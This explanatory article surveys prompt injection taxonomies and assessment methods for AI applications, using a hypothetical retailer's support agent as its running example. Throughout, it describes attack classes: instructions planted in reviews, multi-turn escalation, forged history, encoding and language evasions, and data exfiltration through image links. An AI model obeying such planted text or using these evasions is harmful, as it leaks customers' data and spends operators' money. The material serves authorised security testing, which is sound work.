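# Prompt Injection Taxonomies and Step-by-Step Security Assessments for AI Applications

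## What is prompt injection, and why do testers need catalogues and checklists for it?

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model act on an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Applications built on these models give them the developer's instructions and other people's text together, so anyone whose text reaches the model may be able to steer it. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the server. Security testers test for this weakness by attacking applications with the owner's permission, and some have published catalogues of attacks and step-by-step methods for finding it.

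Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was given a sentence to translate and instead followed an instruction in the sentence. The name is an analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, and strangers soon made it post whatever they liked. In those cases the attacker was also the user, but Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that an attacker can also leave instructions in a web page or an email for somebody else's model to read. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant, among other systems.

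### How an application builds a prompt

A retailer might have a support assistant on its website. The assistant chats with customers, searches help articles and customer reviews, looks up orders and issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks what to do.

Before the model receives that sentence, application code builds a much longer text around it. The text usually starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to discuss only this shop's products and to refund only goods that arrived damaged in the past thirty days. Descriptions of the available tools follow, in this case an order lookup and a refund function. The application then searches the document store for passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches, perhaps an article on returns and two reviews of the kettle. This retrieval pipeline is known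 as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Thacker, who hunts software flaws for bounties and has written a long guide to hacking AI applications, calls the assembled text a "mega prompt". The customer sees only the question and the answer, and the rest of the prompt is hidden context.

The assistant is also an agent, a model that can call tools and take several actions in a row towards a goal. It may first request an order lookup instead of replying to the customer. The application runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines agents by this loop in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Each pass can add text that the developer did not write. Even an order record may contain a delivery note that a customer typed months ago.

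### One stream, no enforced border

Developers label the parts of a chat model's input with special tags that mark text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. These roles are meant to have different authority, so the model should treat a tool result as information and never as a command. But the tags and the text arrive in the same sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, so whether the model respects a tag depends on learned behaviour.

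Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well a model's internal activations reflect the role labels on its text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise five role tags from those activations, using identical passages of web text under each tag so that it could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening placed entirely inside user tags. Style overrode the tags, and the classifier scored the parts written in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning and 2% user text.

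That conversation is a single case on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but a larger test found a similar pattern. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach their goal) rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Labels may still help, but they aren't a boundary that the system enforces.

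A parameterised query sends the command and the data to a database separately, so the database engine cannot run the data as a command. Willison hoped in 2022 for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, technical director David C argues that a complete fix may never come, because a model has no separate categories of instruction and data and only predicts the next token. The blog post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can steer into using privileges the outsider lacks. On this view, the most useful protection is ordinary code that limits what the model's output can trigger. A tester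 therefore has to find out whether an injection can change the model's behaviour and what the surrounding code allows to happen when it does.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker types to the model. A customer of the retailer, for example, might write a message designed to win a refund that the shop's rules forbid. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in content that the model later reads. For example, an attacker posts a kettle review with instructions for the assistant hidden in it. When another customer asks about the kettle weeks later, the retrieval pipeline fetches the review.

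Direct and indirect injection differ in whose authority the attacker uses. A customer who manipulates the assistant into showing their own order history gains nothing. But if the planted review makes the assistant retrieve the order history of another customer who is logged in and send it to the attacker, the attacker has stolen data. NIST notes that the victim of an indirect attack is often the model's primary user. Attackers can also plant instructions outside search results and review pages. Greshake and colleagues list emails that an assistant processes automatically, and text that users copy from a malicious site and paste in themselves.

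A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce content that its maker trained it to refuse, such as getting the retailer's assistant to explain how to build a weapon. Getting an undeserved refund breaks the shop's rule but isn't a jailbreak, because the model's maker didn't train it to refuse refunds. One attack can both jailbreak the model and break the shop's rule, since an attacker may use jailbreak techniques to make the model follow planted instructions.

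Not everyone defines these terms this way. Thacker counts any untrusted data entering an AI system as prompt injection, and also applies "jailbreak" to output that violates the application developer's policy. Lasso Security concedes in *A Standardization Guide to Prompt Injection* that the field has no settled definition, and Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) complain in *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all.

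The distinction helps to decide who must fix what. Thacker holds the model's provider and the application's developer jointly responsible for resistance to hostile input, and the developer responsible for logins, permissions, data and tools. Bounty programmes usually turn down jailbreaks because the company running the application did not train the model. Thacker is unsure whether an airline chatbot that wrongly tells a customer a refund is due has a vulnerability, and the guide lists the case under "flaws". The same manipulation is more serious with the retailer's assistant, which can call the refund function and pay out money.

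### Where the retailer's trust boundaries run

A trust boundary is a place where data or a request passes from a party with less authority to a component with more, so a check belongs there.

One boundary lies between the customer and the application. Logging in establishes who the customer is, but it doesn't show whether the message is honest. Another boundary lies between the public and the document store, and a retailer overlooks it by thinking of everything in that store as its own content. Staff write the help articles and any customer can write a review, yet both go into the same search index and reach the model in the same prompt.

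The most important boundary is between the model and its tools. Suppose the order service takes the customer's identity from the login session and refuses every order that belongs to someone else. If injected text makes the model request a stranger's order, the request fails. If the service instead accepts any order number the model supplies, only the model's behavior protects other customers' orders. Similarly, a limit on refund amounts and a check on the delivery date are reliable only if the refund service applies them itself, however clearly the system prompt states them.

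The last boundary is between the model's reply and the customer's browser. Replies can contain links and images, and Thacker describes how an image address can carry private data to an attacker's server when the browser loads the image.

Nothing in the prompt reliably separates one party's text from another's. David C relays a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this would bar the assistant from issuing refunds once it had read a review, which might be most of the time. The retailer could keep reviews out of refund conversations or have a person approve the payments. Both options have drawbacks, and a test can show whether the less burdensome arrangement resists prompt injection.

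### Red teaming and penetration testing

In its narrower sense, AI red teaming means testing the model itself for harmful or forbidden output. An AI penetration test is an authorised attack on the whole application, including the model, data, tools, interfaces and infrastructure. A red team that tests only the retailer's model might find that it can be provoked into producing abusive output, but miss that the refund service doesn't check who owns an order.

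The term "red teaming" came from cybersecurity, where it had a broader meaning. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes cybersecurity red teams as modelling realistic threats and imitating actual adversaries. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, observes that AI red teaming often amounts to trying prompts, which some experts consider closer to stress testing.

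Many practitioners keep the broad sense. *Why “AI Pentesting” is the Wrong Term* (Goh, 2026) uses the labels almost exactly the other way round. It uses "AI pentesting" for what vendors sell when they run a list of injections against an isolated model, and "red teaming" for the full attack through the company's network. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) treats vulnerability assessment, penetration testing and red teaming as separate techniques. LevelBlue, a security company that sells red team assessments, says they start from what a realistic attacker could achieve rather than whether each component is secure. Because usage varies, a buyer can learn more from a contract's scope than from its title.

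Sources disagree about terminology but largely agree that testers should assess more than the model. Miessler's *The AI Attack Surface Map v1.0* (2023) includes assistants, agents, tools and storage as well as models, and announces a forthcoming attack methodology with the security tester Jason Haddix. Haddix's conference talk *Attacking AI* (2026) contrasts the assessment of AI-enabled systems with the academic red-team material that dominates the subject. SpecterOps' *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026) attributes most of the risk in companies' AI systems to familiar security failures in systems with wider access. That is a consultant's impression from client work rather than a count, but the retailer's refund service shows how it could be true.

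### Taxonomies, risk lists, procedures and checklists

A conventional software test specifies an input and the correct output. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* describes a chatbot whose one rule was never to reveal its system prompt. The team had tested it against known jailbreak patterns, and coverage looked fine. Two days after launch, a user extracted the instructions with a variation the automated suite had never tried. An attacker can rephrase a request endlessly, so more test prompts would have helped only by luck. Testers therefore need to group attacks by how they work, so that a few variants can represent each class, and to keep track of which parts of the application they haven't tested. Four kinds of document help with this, and people often mistake one for another.

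A taxonomy is an organized catalogue of possible attacks. According to Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1*, the taxonomy from Haddix's firm Arcanum sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the manipulation, the disguise and the point of entry. NIST's catalogue is broader and includes the poisoning of training data. A taxonomy gives testers ideas beyond the few tricks everyone remembers, and shared names for attacks so they can compare results. But it doesn't show the retailer's tester which entries apply to this assistant or when to stop.

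A ranked risk list reflects its compilers' opinion of which risks matter most. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, reissued the best-known one, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, in August. Prompt injection came first for the third year in a row despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, so the ranking is best read as a judgement about danger rather than a tally of past harm. Such a list is useful for persuading a manager to pay for a test, but it is too coarse to guide one. A single entry covers both the retailer's chat window and its reviews, and the ranking does not account for the refund function.

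A testing procedure puts the work in order. In OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, testers set objectives and scope, study the system, identify threats and design attack scenarios before they run any tests. OWASP's *Resources Library* also offers a red-teaming manual in eight phases, and Arcanum's assessment method has seven steps. The order is useful early on because testers find out, for example, that reviews feed the prompt before they spend three days testing the chat window. But a procedure doesn't supply the attacks, so two testers who follow the same steps but know different attacks can report different findings.

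A checklist records what testers must not forget. *OWASP GenAI Security*, OWASP Hub's directory of the foundation's projects, includes governance checklists. For the retailer, one line might read, "Does the refund service confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer?" Checklists catch omissions, and a team can run the same one after every release without an expert present. However, a tick shows only that somebody looked, perhaps briefly. A checklist also doesn't cover dangers its author didn't think of, and this is much of Goh's objection to vendors who sell the list as the whole test.

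## What does the Arcanum taxonomy contain, and how does a tester use it?

The Arcanum taxonomy has four parts: intents (what the attacker wants), techniques (how the text manipulates the model), evasions (how the attacker disguises the text) and inputs (where the text enters the application). In his newsletter, Executive Offense, Haddix writes that he built the taxonomy for auditors and penetration testers and arranged it to match the way they attack. Version 1.6.1, from mid-2026, has 172 entries. Each entry has a card on a free interactive page, with examples and links to related entries.

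The split lets a tester change one part of an attack and keep the rest. If the retailer's assistant rejects a message that asks for a forbidden refund, the tester can disguise the same message or plant it in a product review. If the disguised version succeeds, the weak point is probably a filter that looks for particular wording. If only the version in the review succeeds, the application probably checks what customers type but not what it retrieves.

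### Intents

An intent defines what counts as success, so it has to be specific enough to test. "Make the assistant refund an order from four months ago" is specific enough because the tester can look for the payment afterwards, while "make the assistant misbehave" is too vague.

OWASP's *Prompt Injection Testing*, a procedure based on the taxonomy, lists 13 intents. One is System Prompt Leak, in which the attacker wants the developer's hidden instructions. These may contain nothing sensitive, or they may include a password, so testing for this intent mostly checks what the developer put in the prompt. Another is Business Integrity, in which the attacker wants the application to act against the company's interests, for instance by granting a refund that the company forbids.

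Version 1.6.1 added nine intents. In Denial of Wallet, the attacker uses up the application owner's token budget, for example by triggering very long answers or endless tool calls. This tests the spending limit for each customer. In Cross-Tenant Data Leakage, the attacker logs in as one customer, or tenant, of a shared system and tries to get another tenant's data. This tests whether the search index and the order service check who is making the request. Sensitive Data Exfiltration is broader and covers getting anyone's private data out of the system.

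### Techniques

The older techniques mostly fit in a single message. Framing presents a forbidden request as part of an acceptable task, such as a translation or a quality check. Rule Addition adds a rule written like the developer's own, which can work because the model receives both in one stream. End Sequences imitate the markers that close one part of a prompt, so the model may treat what follows as a new part with more authority. An application can defend against this by removing such markers from outside text. Variable Expansion splits a request into harmless-looking fragments and has the model join them, which defeats a filter that checks each fragment alone.

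Haddix considers single-message jailbreaks outdated, and many of the 41 techniques added in version 1.6.1 spread an attack over a conversation. Crescendo starts with a harmless question and escalates in small steps, each reasonable given the one before. It tests whether the application's safeguards check the whole conversation or only the latest message. In Echo Chamber, the attacker plants ideas over several turns and then gets the model to cite its own earlier output as justification. The release note gives no success rates, so the selection of techniques rests on Haddix's experience as a tester.

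In History Fabrication, an attacker forges earlier turns in which the model appears to have agreed to help. Some applications let the customer's browser send back the full conversation with every message, and an attacker can edit that copy. Storing the conversation on the server prevents this, although an attacker can still paste a fake transcript into a message. Many-Shot Jailbreaking fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, and the model continues the pattern. Haddix classifies it as a multi-turn attack, but all the invented turns can arrive in one long message, so limiting message length can help.

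The agentic techniques exploit a model's ability to call tools. Tool-Definition Injection hides instructions in a tool's description, which the application places in the prompt before the customer types anything. The retailer's developers wrote their own tool descriptions, but a company that connects outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data, may be importing descriptions that strangers wrote. In a Tool Rug Pull, a tool is harmless when the company approves it and becomes malicious later. A tester can use this technique to find out whether anyone checks a tool again after an update.

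Confused Deputy is the misuse of borrowed privileges that David C warns about. A permission check in the service behind the tool guards against it. Function-Call Parameter Smuggling works through the structured values a model fills in when it calls a tool. On the retailer's site, these might be an order number and a refund amount. The same kind of check should cover them.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Chain-of-Thought Spoofing, Reasoning Dilution and Thinking-Mode Manipulation interfere with those steps. Spoofing supplies fake reasoning that leads to the attacker's conclusion, and may exploit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. An application developer can do less about these techniques than about a badly checked refund, because the defence depends largely on how the model's maker trained it.

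### Evasions and the controls they test

An evasion changes how an attack looks but not its purpose. The OWASP procedure sorts 20 evasions into encoding, language, structural and advanced groups. The advanced group includes evasions that test quite different controls, so a tester is better off separating hidden text from links.

| Class | How the disguise works | Control it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding: Base64, hexadecimal, Morse code, ciphers, mathematical notation | The suspicious words disappear, but the model can recover them | Whether filters decode text before they check it |
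| Language: other languages, invented languages, phonetic spelling, emoji, verse | The meaning survives in wording unlike the examples that trained the filter | Whether the filter works beyond ordinary English prose |
| Structure: JSON or XML wrapping, Markdown, odd spacing, changed case | Formatting breaks up known patterns or makes an instruction resemble data | Whether the application puts text into a standard form before filtering |
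| Hidden text: steganography, bidirectional text override | A human reader and the model receive different text | Removal of invisible characters, and review by people |
| Links: link smuggling | A web address carries instructions or private data | Checks on links and images, especially in the model's replies |

Steganography hides a message inside other content. Bidirectional override makes text display in a different order from how it is stored, using the control characters that let Arabic and English share a line. Version 1.6.1 added bidirectional override, along with Adversarial Poetry, which puts the request in verse, and Symbolic Math Encoding.

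In one case study from a 2026 talk by Haddix, ASCII encoding, which writes characters as numbers, got past the guardrails of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, according to a summary on daily.dev. A filter can decode input before checking it, but only from formats that its developer anticipated. Haddix mentions "bring your own encoding" in Executive Offense's *Post Hacker Summer Camp Issue Pt 1*. The name suggests that the attacker supplies the encoding scheme along with the message, in which case a list of known encodings won't help.

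Testers can easily misread a failed evasion. A Base64 message may fail because the filter caught it or because the model was too weak to decode it. In the second case, the retailer could lose its protection by upgrading the model. Testers can also misread a successful evasion. If the application has no filter, the plain message would have worked too, and the finding should describe the missing filter instead of the disguise. For that reason, the OWASP procedure has testers try the plain form first and add disguises only after something blocks it.

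### Inputs

OWASP lists two direct inputs, chat messages and API parameters. The indirect inputs are uploaded files, fetched web pages, retrieved documents, tool outputs and MCP resources.

These inputs behave so differently that a tester learns little about one by testing another. An uploaded file may contain text that is invisible on the page but that the application still extracts. A web page can change after somebody has checked it. A planted review has no effect unless the search retrieves it, so the attacker must write it to resemble a question that customers ask. The retailer's assistant has at least three inputs: the chat window, the reviews and the delivery notes in the order records. A tester who has read just the marketing description would probably find only the chat window.

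Inputs are also the part that developers can use most directly, because each input is a place in the retailer's own system where a programmer can add a check, while an intent only describes what an attacker wants.

### How three parts became four

The taxonomy started as a folder of text files. SourcePulse's *arc_pi_taxonomy*, a snapshot from January 2026, dates the repository to ten months earlier. The early front page, Arcanum's *Prompt Injection Taxonomy*, lists only intents, techniques and evasions. Arcanum also provided a table for assessing the infrastructure around a model and a list of probes for identifying web forms that feed into a model. Arcanum was therefore concerned with entry points from the start, although the taxonomy did not classify them.

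Version 1.5 made inputs the fourth part and added the interactive page, as Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy v1.5* announced. The security newsletter tl;dr sec's *#310* covered the release in January 2026. Version 1.6.1 expanded the taxonomy from 107 entries to 172, retired the individual text files, and made the interactive page the authoritative copy.

The release note lists 41 new techniques, 12 evasions and 9 intents, which account for 62 of the 65 additions. Another may be Function-Call Parameter Smuggling, which an outside contributor supplied and the note lists separately. It is technique 70, and if the 41 new techniques run consecutively from Crescendo, technique 29, they end at 69. The remaining two could be inputs, the only part of the taxonomy for which the note lists nothing new, but that is a guess.

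Anyone who learned the taxonomy from Haddix's talks may remember a different fourth part. Coconote's *AI Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), notes on an August 2025 video interview, lists intents, techniques, evasions and "utilities", as does the daily.dev summary of the 2026 talk. Conference Intel's *KEYNOTE*, which covers a talk from summer 2025, lists only the first three.

A utility helps a tester build an attack. Coconote's example is the "syntactic anti-classifier", which replaces words that would trigger a filter with synonyms or indirect phrasing. In the published scheme, it would fit best under evasions. The talks model the scheme on Metasploit, a toolkit in which penetration testers assemble an attack from interchangeable modules. The idea of utilities may have come from Metasploit's auxiliary modules, which do supporting jobs.

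Utilities make sense in a talk about how to build attacks, but inputs are more useful in a report. The retailer knows where to start repairs if it learns that an attack came in through a review, but not if it learns only that the attack used a synonym generator.

### Codes, mappings and one attack in four parts

Since version 1.6.1, every entry has had a permanent code. Each code consists of PIT, a letter for the part of the taxonomy and the entry's number, which the table below gives as NN where the exact number doesn't matter. The letter is I for an intent, T for a technique, E for an evasion and N for an input. A tester can cite Crescendo in a finding as PIT-T-29, and the client can look it up even if Arcanum later moves the entry. OWASP's procedure numbers its intents separately, from INT-01 to INT-13, so a report has to make clear which scheme its codes come from.

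Suppose a customer wants a refund for a kettle that arrived four months ago, and the assistant has a filter that works well in English. The customer writes in Welsh, starts with ordinary questions about returns, and gradually moves towards the refund until the assistant pays it.

| Part | Code | Entry | In this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | PIT-I-NN | Business Integrity | Get a refund that the shop's rules forbid |
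| Technique | PIT-T-29 | Crescendo | Escalate over several messages |
| Evasion | PIT-E-NN | Alternate language | Write in Welsh to get past the English filter |
| Input | PIT-N-NN | Chat | Type the messages into the shop's chat window |

The four entries describe the attack well enough for another tester to attempt something similar. They don't record that the refund service paid without checking the delivery date, which is the most important fact for the retailer. Adding that check would stop this attack and every variant of it, in any language. OWASP therefore asks testers to record the four-part path along with the exact text, the severity, the failure to detect the attack and the fix.

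Most entries also have an "Also Known As" list of names from other frameworks, including OWASP's lists, NIST's catalogue and MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. These names help when a client's compliance department works in OWASP terms, but they aren't exact equivalents, because a single OWASP risk such as prompt injection covers many Arcanum techniques.

Tags show whether an attacker can deliver an entry directly, indirectly or both ways. A LOCAL flag marks attacks that require the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or other internals. Some of these attacks calculate how small changes in the text would shift the model's output, which an attacker can't do through a website. A tester who has only the retailer's chat window can skip LOCAL attacks, unless the assistant runs on an openly published model that the tester can download.

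The file taxonomy.json also contains all of this in machine-readable form, so testers can connect the taxonomy to a scanner or reporting system. The early repository is under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which allows anyone to copy, adapt and sell the material with credit. SourcePulse gives the required credit as "Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy by Jason Haddix (Arcanum Information Security)".

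### From 900 cases to 89

Because the parts combine, the number of possible tests grows quickly. OWASP's 13 intents, 18 techniques and 20 evasions make 4,680 combinations, and its seven inputs bring the total to 32,760, which is too many to run by hand.

For the retailer, a tester might begin with a more modest selection:

- **5 intents:** an improper refund, another customer's data, the system prompt, a drained token budget and a jailbreak.
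- **10 techniques:** Framing, Rule Addition, End Sequences, Variable Expansion, Crescendo, Echo Chamber, History Fabrication, Function-Call Parameter Smuggling, Tool-Definition Injection and Tool Rug Pull.
- **6 evasions:** five disguises, with plain text counted as the sixth option.
- **3 inputs:** the chat window, the reviews and the delivery notes.

That still makes 5 × 10 × 6 × 3 = 900 cases, which would take 75 hours at five minutes each. Because a model's answers vary, a careful tester would want to repeat many of them.

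Some cases don't apply to this architecture. The retailer wrote both of its tools and their descriptions, so the tester can drop Tool-Definition Injection and Tool Rug Pull after confirming that no outside party can change either. That leaves eight techniques and 720 cases. Crescendo and Echo Chamber need a conversation of several turns, so they work only in the chat window. The other six can go through any of the three inputs. This reduces the pairs of technique and input from 24 to 20, and the cases from 720 to 600.

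Running everything in plain text first reduces the number further, to 20 pairs times 5 intents, or 100 cases. The tester then considers what the business could lose. Improper refunds cost money and leaked orders expose customers, so both intents keep all 20 pairs, for 40 cases. If the system prompt contains no secrets, the token budget has a hard limit and a rude answer would only be embarrassing, each of the other three intents might get one promising technique at each input, which adds nine cases for a total of 49.

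The tester tries disguises last. If the filter blocks 8 of the 49 plain attempts, the tester retries those 8 with each of the five disguises, which adds 40 cases. The resulting 89 cases take about seven and a half hours, not counting repeats.

The plan saves work, but it would miss any case where the model ignores the plain version and follows the one in verse. This could happen because verse may affect the model as well as the filter. The tester has also relied on the retailer's account of its own limits. If the hard limit on the token budget turns out to be only a monthly email warning, the tester will have given one of the intents too low a priority.

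OWASP similarly advises testing high-impact intents first, then indirect inputs, then disguises that might get past whatever blocked the direct attempts. In *How to Do Prompt Injection Testing on an Agent*, Ben Naim (2026), a vice-president at the security vendor ARMO, reduces the set further, to fewer than ten tests. Ben Naim starts with what the agent can cause to happen and asks which of those consequences have a gate in front of them. For each ungated consequence, the tester runs one plain-language test, delivered through content the agent already reads. Ben Naim argues that because attackers can always rephrase, testers can't use a score against known attack texts to judge how the agent will handle others.

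That is a good argument against treating 900 passes as ten times safer than 90, but a weaker one for running only one test per consequence. If the single planted review succeeds, the retailer knows the attack works, but a review that fails may have failed because of poor wording, so the tester needs other ways to try the same thing. A sensible compromise is to choose the intents from Ben Naim's list of consequences and use the taxonomy to vary whichever attempts fail.

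### Do the four parts stay independent?

Multiplying the parts assumes that a tester can change one without affecting the others. This holds up fairly well for intents and techniques. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks from a large competition. The same rhetorical move got a fake executive approval past an expenses agent and inflated an industrial order fiftyfold on a supply agent, so one manipulation can serve quite different goals. The sample contains only winning attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how often a move that worked on one agent failed on another.

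Techniques and inputs are much less independent, as the pruning suggested. Crescendo takes several turns, so it can't fit in a single review, and the name Tool-Definition Injection specifies its input. The version 1.5 announcement describes techniques as ranging from direct injection to indirect injection through outside data, which is a distinction between inputs. The direct and indirect delivery tags in version 1.6.1 look like an improvement, because they record which kind of delivery a technique is limited to without making delivery itself a technique.

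The line between techniques and evasions is also blurred. OWASP's list includes Binary Streams and Spatial Byte Arrays among the techniques, although both names suggest encodings. Link Injection is listed as a technique but link smuggling as an evasion, so two competent testers could easily file the same malicious image address under different headings. The word "jailbreak" in a name doesn't show which part of the taxonomy an entry belongs to, because "Jailbreak" is an intent and Many-Shot Jailbreaking is a technique.

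Intents pose a different problem because a tester chooses them, but a defender using the taxonomy to sort real attacks may have to guess them. A retailer that finds a strange instruction in a review can see the input, and probably the manipulation and disguise, but may not know the purpose. Someone who makes the assistant list its tools could be curious or preparing to steal orders.

In *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*, Lu (2026) writes that the catch-all term "prompt injection" had come to cover delivery, behaviour, intent, impact and technique. Arcanum's four parts separate most of these but do not record impact. An attempt to steal order records gets the same four codes whether the order service refuses the request or returns ten thousand addresses.

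The overlaps barely affect a tester looking for ideas, but they can mislead a company that counts findings by category. If its count of evasions has fallen by half since last year, the reason may only be that a different tester put similar findings in other categories. The 900 cases are also a rough upper limit, since some combinations are impossible and others are the same test under two names.

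### One firm's catalogue

Arcanum decides what enters the taxonomy, what each entry is called and which entries count as duplicates. Outsiders can propose changes, and version 1.6.1 included the first technique from a community contributor. Central control let Arcanum add 65 entries in one release, which a standards committee would struggle to match. But an entry's presence shows only that Haddix and his colleagues thought it worth including. They may also miss attacks on systems that their clients don't use.

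Arcanum sells penetration tests, AI security consulting and a course called Attacking AI, so it has some reason to prefer a long and alarming list, although giving the list away also helps its competitors. A bigger concern for buyers is a tester who presents the number of entries covered as a measure of quality, because a tester could try a hundred techniques against the chat window and still leave the reviews untested.

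The licence would let others continue from the last open version if Arcanum lost interest or began charging. OWASP's *Secure Agent Playbook* (2026), a collection of security procedures for AI agents to follow, already contains an adaptation. The adaptation has 51 intents, techniques and evasions, fewer than half of the 107 entries that Arcanum had before version 1.6.1, and it omits the Crescendo technique. A team that tests with it may believe it has covered the whole Arcanum taxonomy, so a test report should name the version as well as the codes.

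## How do other published taxonomies classify the same attacks?

Suppose the hidden instructions in the planted kettle review make the retailer's assistant look up a logged-in customer's latest order and write the details into the address of an image in its reply. When the customer's browser loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server.

Arcanum's taxonomy would record the attack's goal, manipulation, disguise and point of entry, but other publishers divide the same attack differently. HiddenLayer, Lasso Security and CrowdStrike, which all sell security products, concentrate on the text that manipulates the model. MITRE, NIST and Cisco catalogue attacks on whole AI systems, and only a few of their many entries cover prompt injection.

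### HackAPrompt, 2023

An early taxonomy came from HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest that invited people around the world to attack three leading language models with prompts in their own words. The organisers collected more than 600,000 adversarial prompts and published them with a taxonomy of the types. Schneier (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Attacks*, describes the "compound instruction attack", in which one prompt combines several instructions, as the most common successful strategy. Schneier's example asks the model for a fixed phrase and adds a condition about punctuation.

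That condition would matter a lot if a judge compared the output with the target character by character, because a stray full stop would make the attempt fail. Some of the strategy's success may therefore be due to the scoring. The most common winning strategy also isn't necessarily the one most likely to work, since contestants tend to copy what they have seen succeed.

The contestants typed their attacks, so the collection provides little evidence about planted text like the kettle review, and the models are now several generations old. Still, the organisers could check their categories against a huge record of attempts, whereas Arcanum's selection is based largely on Haddix's experience.

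### Sorting by the wording of the prompt

HiddenLayer's taxonomy of adversarial prompt engineering (APE), described by Parker and colleagues in June 2025, has three levels for what an observer can see. The first is the prompt, which is the exact text. The second is the technique, a pattern that recurs across prompts, such as refusal suppression, which forbids the model from using words that express refusal. The third is the tactic, which groups techniques that exploit a similar weakness. For example, the tactic Context Manipulation includes Tool Call Spoofing and Conversation Spoofing. Objectives, such as data theft, form a separate layer.

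Parker and colleagues meant their taxonomy as a sub-tree under the prompt injection entries in OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS. They accept that categories overlap, that an innocent prompt can match a technique, and that a malicious prompt may use no special technique. For example, a review that politely asked the assistant to include the order details could work as an attack and still leave the technique field blank.

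The objectives were the weaker half of the first version. Lu describes a flat list of nine objectives of different kinds. Data leakage may be an attacker's goal, but filter evasion is usually a step toward one. The June 2026 revision replaced the list with three impacts from conventional security (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and put specific objectives under each. Under confidentiality, an analyst can now distinguish between theft of a user's data, leakage between customers and leakage from a retrieval pipeline.

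Lu also added three techniques. In Refusal Hijacking, the attacker dictates the form of the refusal so that it contains the forbidden material. A scanner that counts any reply beginning with an apology as a pass would miss this attack. Safety / Judge Model Manipulation tests whether the attacker's text can influence a second model that checks the first one's work. Pretexting invents a scenario that makes a request look legitimate.

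At the same time, HiddenLayer removed four techniques and demoted three others to subtypes or examples. It removed Zero-Shot Prompting because the technique overlapped with ordinary prompting. Lu argues that a taxonomy that includes every possible prompt pattern becomes too noisy to help defenders. Arcanum, by contrast, added 65 entries in the same year. A long list helps testers who need ideas, while people labelling thousands of alerts need categories that their colleagues would apply in the same way.

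Lasso Security also separates technique from intent. It defines a technique as a deliberate change to a prompt that raises the chance of an intent succeeding, so a technique can also serve a harmless purpose. Its guide has nine classes, including role-play, encoding, payload splitting and social engineering. Some classes overlap. For example, reverse psychology can count as role-play or social engineering, depending on how the attacker uses it.

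The guide covers intent in less detail. It discusses only two intents, system prompt leakage and jailbreaks, and neither includes the theft of order details. Lasso defines prompt injection as manipulating a model into behaviour that it should otherwise refuse. This definition fits jailbreaks better than the kettle review, because looking up a customer's own order is the assistant's normal job, and the harm comes from where the details go afterwards.

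CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, a chart formerly published by Pangea, groups more than 220 named techniques under direct injection, indirect injection and the attacker's prompting method. This separates how an injection reaches the application from how it is worded, so a tester can describe the same wording whether it appears in a chat message or a review. CrowdStrike doesn't advertise a branch for the attacker's goal.

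CrowdStrike's chart does not necessarily cover more than Arcanum's 172 entries, which also include goals, disguises and inputs. Publishers divide techniques at different levels of detail. Lasso has five subcategories for attacks that exploit language differences, while HiddenLayer merged one such technique into another in its 2026 revision.

### Sorting by what happens to the system

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built ATLAS on the pattern of ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, from Reconnaissance to Impact. In ATLAS, a tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. HiddenLayer uses "tactic" for a family of manipulations, so the term is ambiguous in a report that doesn't name the scheme.

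MITRE classifies LLM Prompt Injection as technique AML.T0051, under the tactic Execution. The fit is awkward because MITRE still defines Execution as an attempt to run malicious code, and the kettle review contains only English sentences. The technique has three variants. Direct (AML.T0051.000) and Indirect (AML.T0051.001) have their usual meanings. Triggered (AML.T0051.002) means that a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the prompt.

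MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records the addition of the Triggered variant and several entries for agents and their tools. ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity label. Direct injection is "Realized", while the indirect and triggered variants are "Demonstrated". The labels suggest that MITRE has firmer evidence of real attackers using direct injection than using the other two variants, which is relevant when a vendor claims that indirect or triggered attacks are common.

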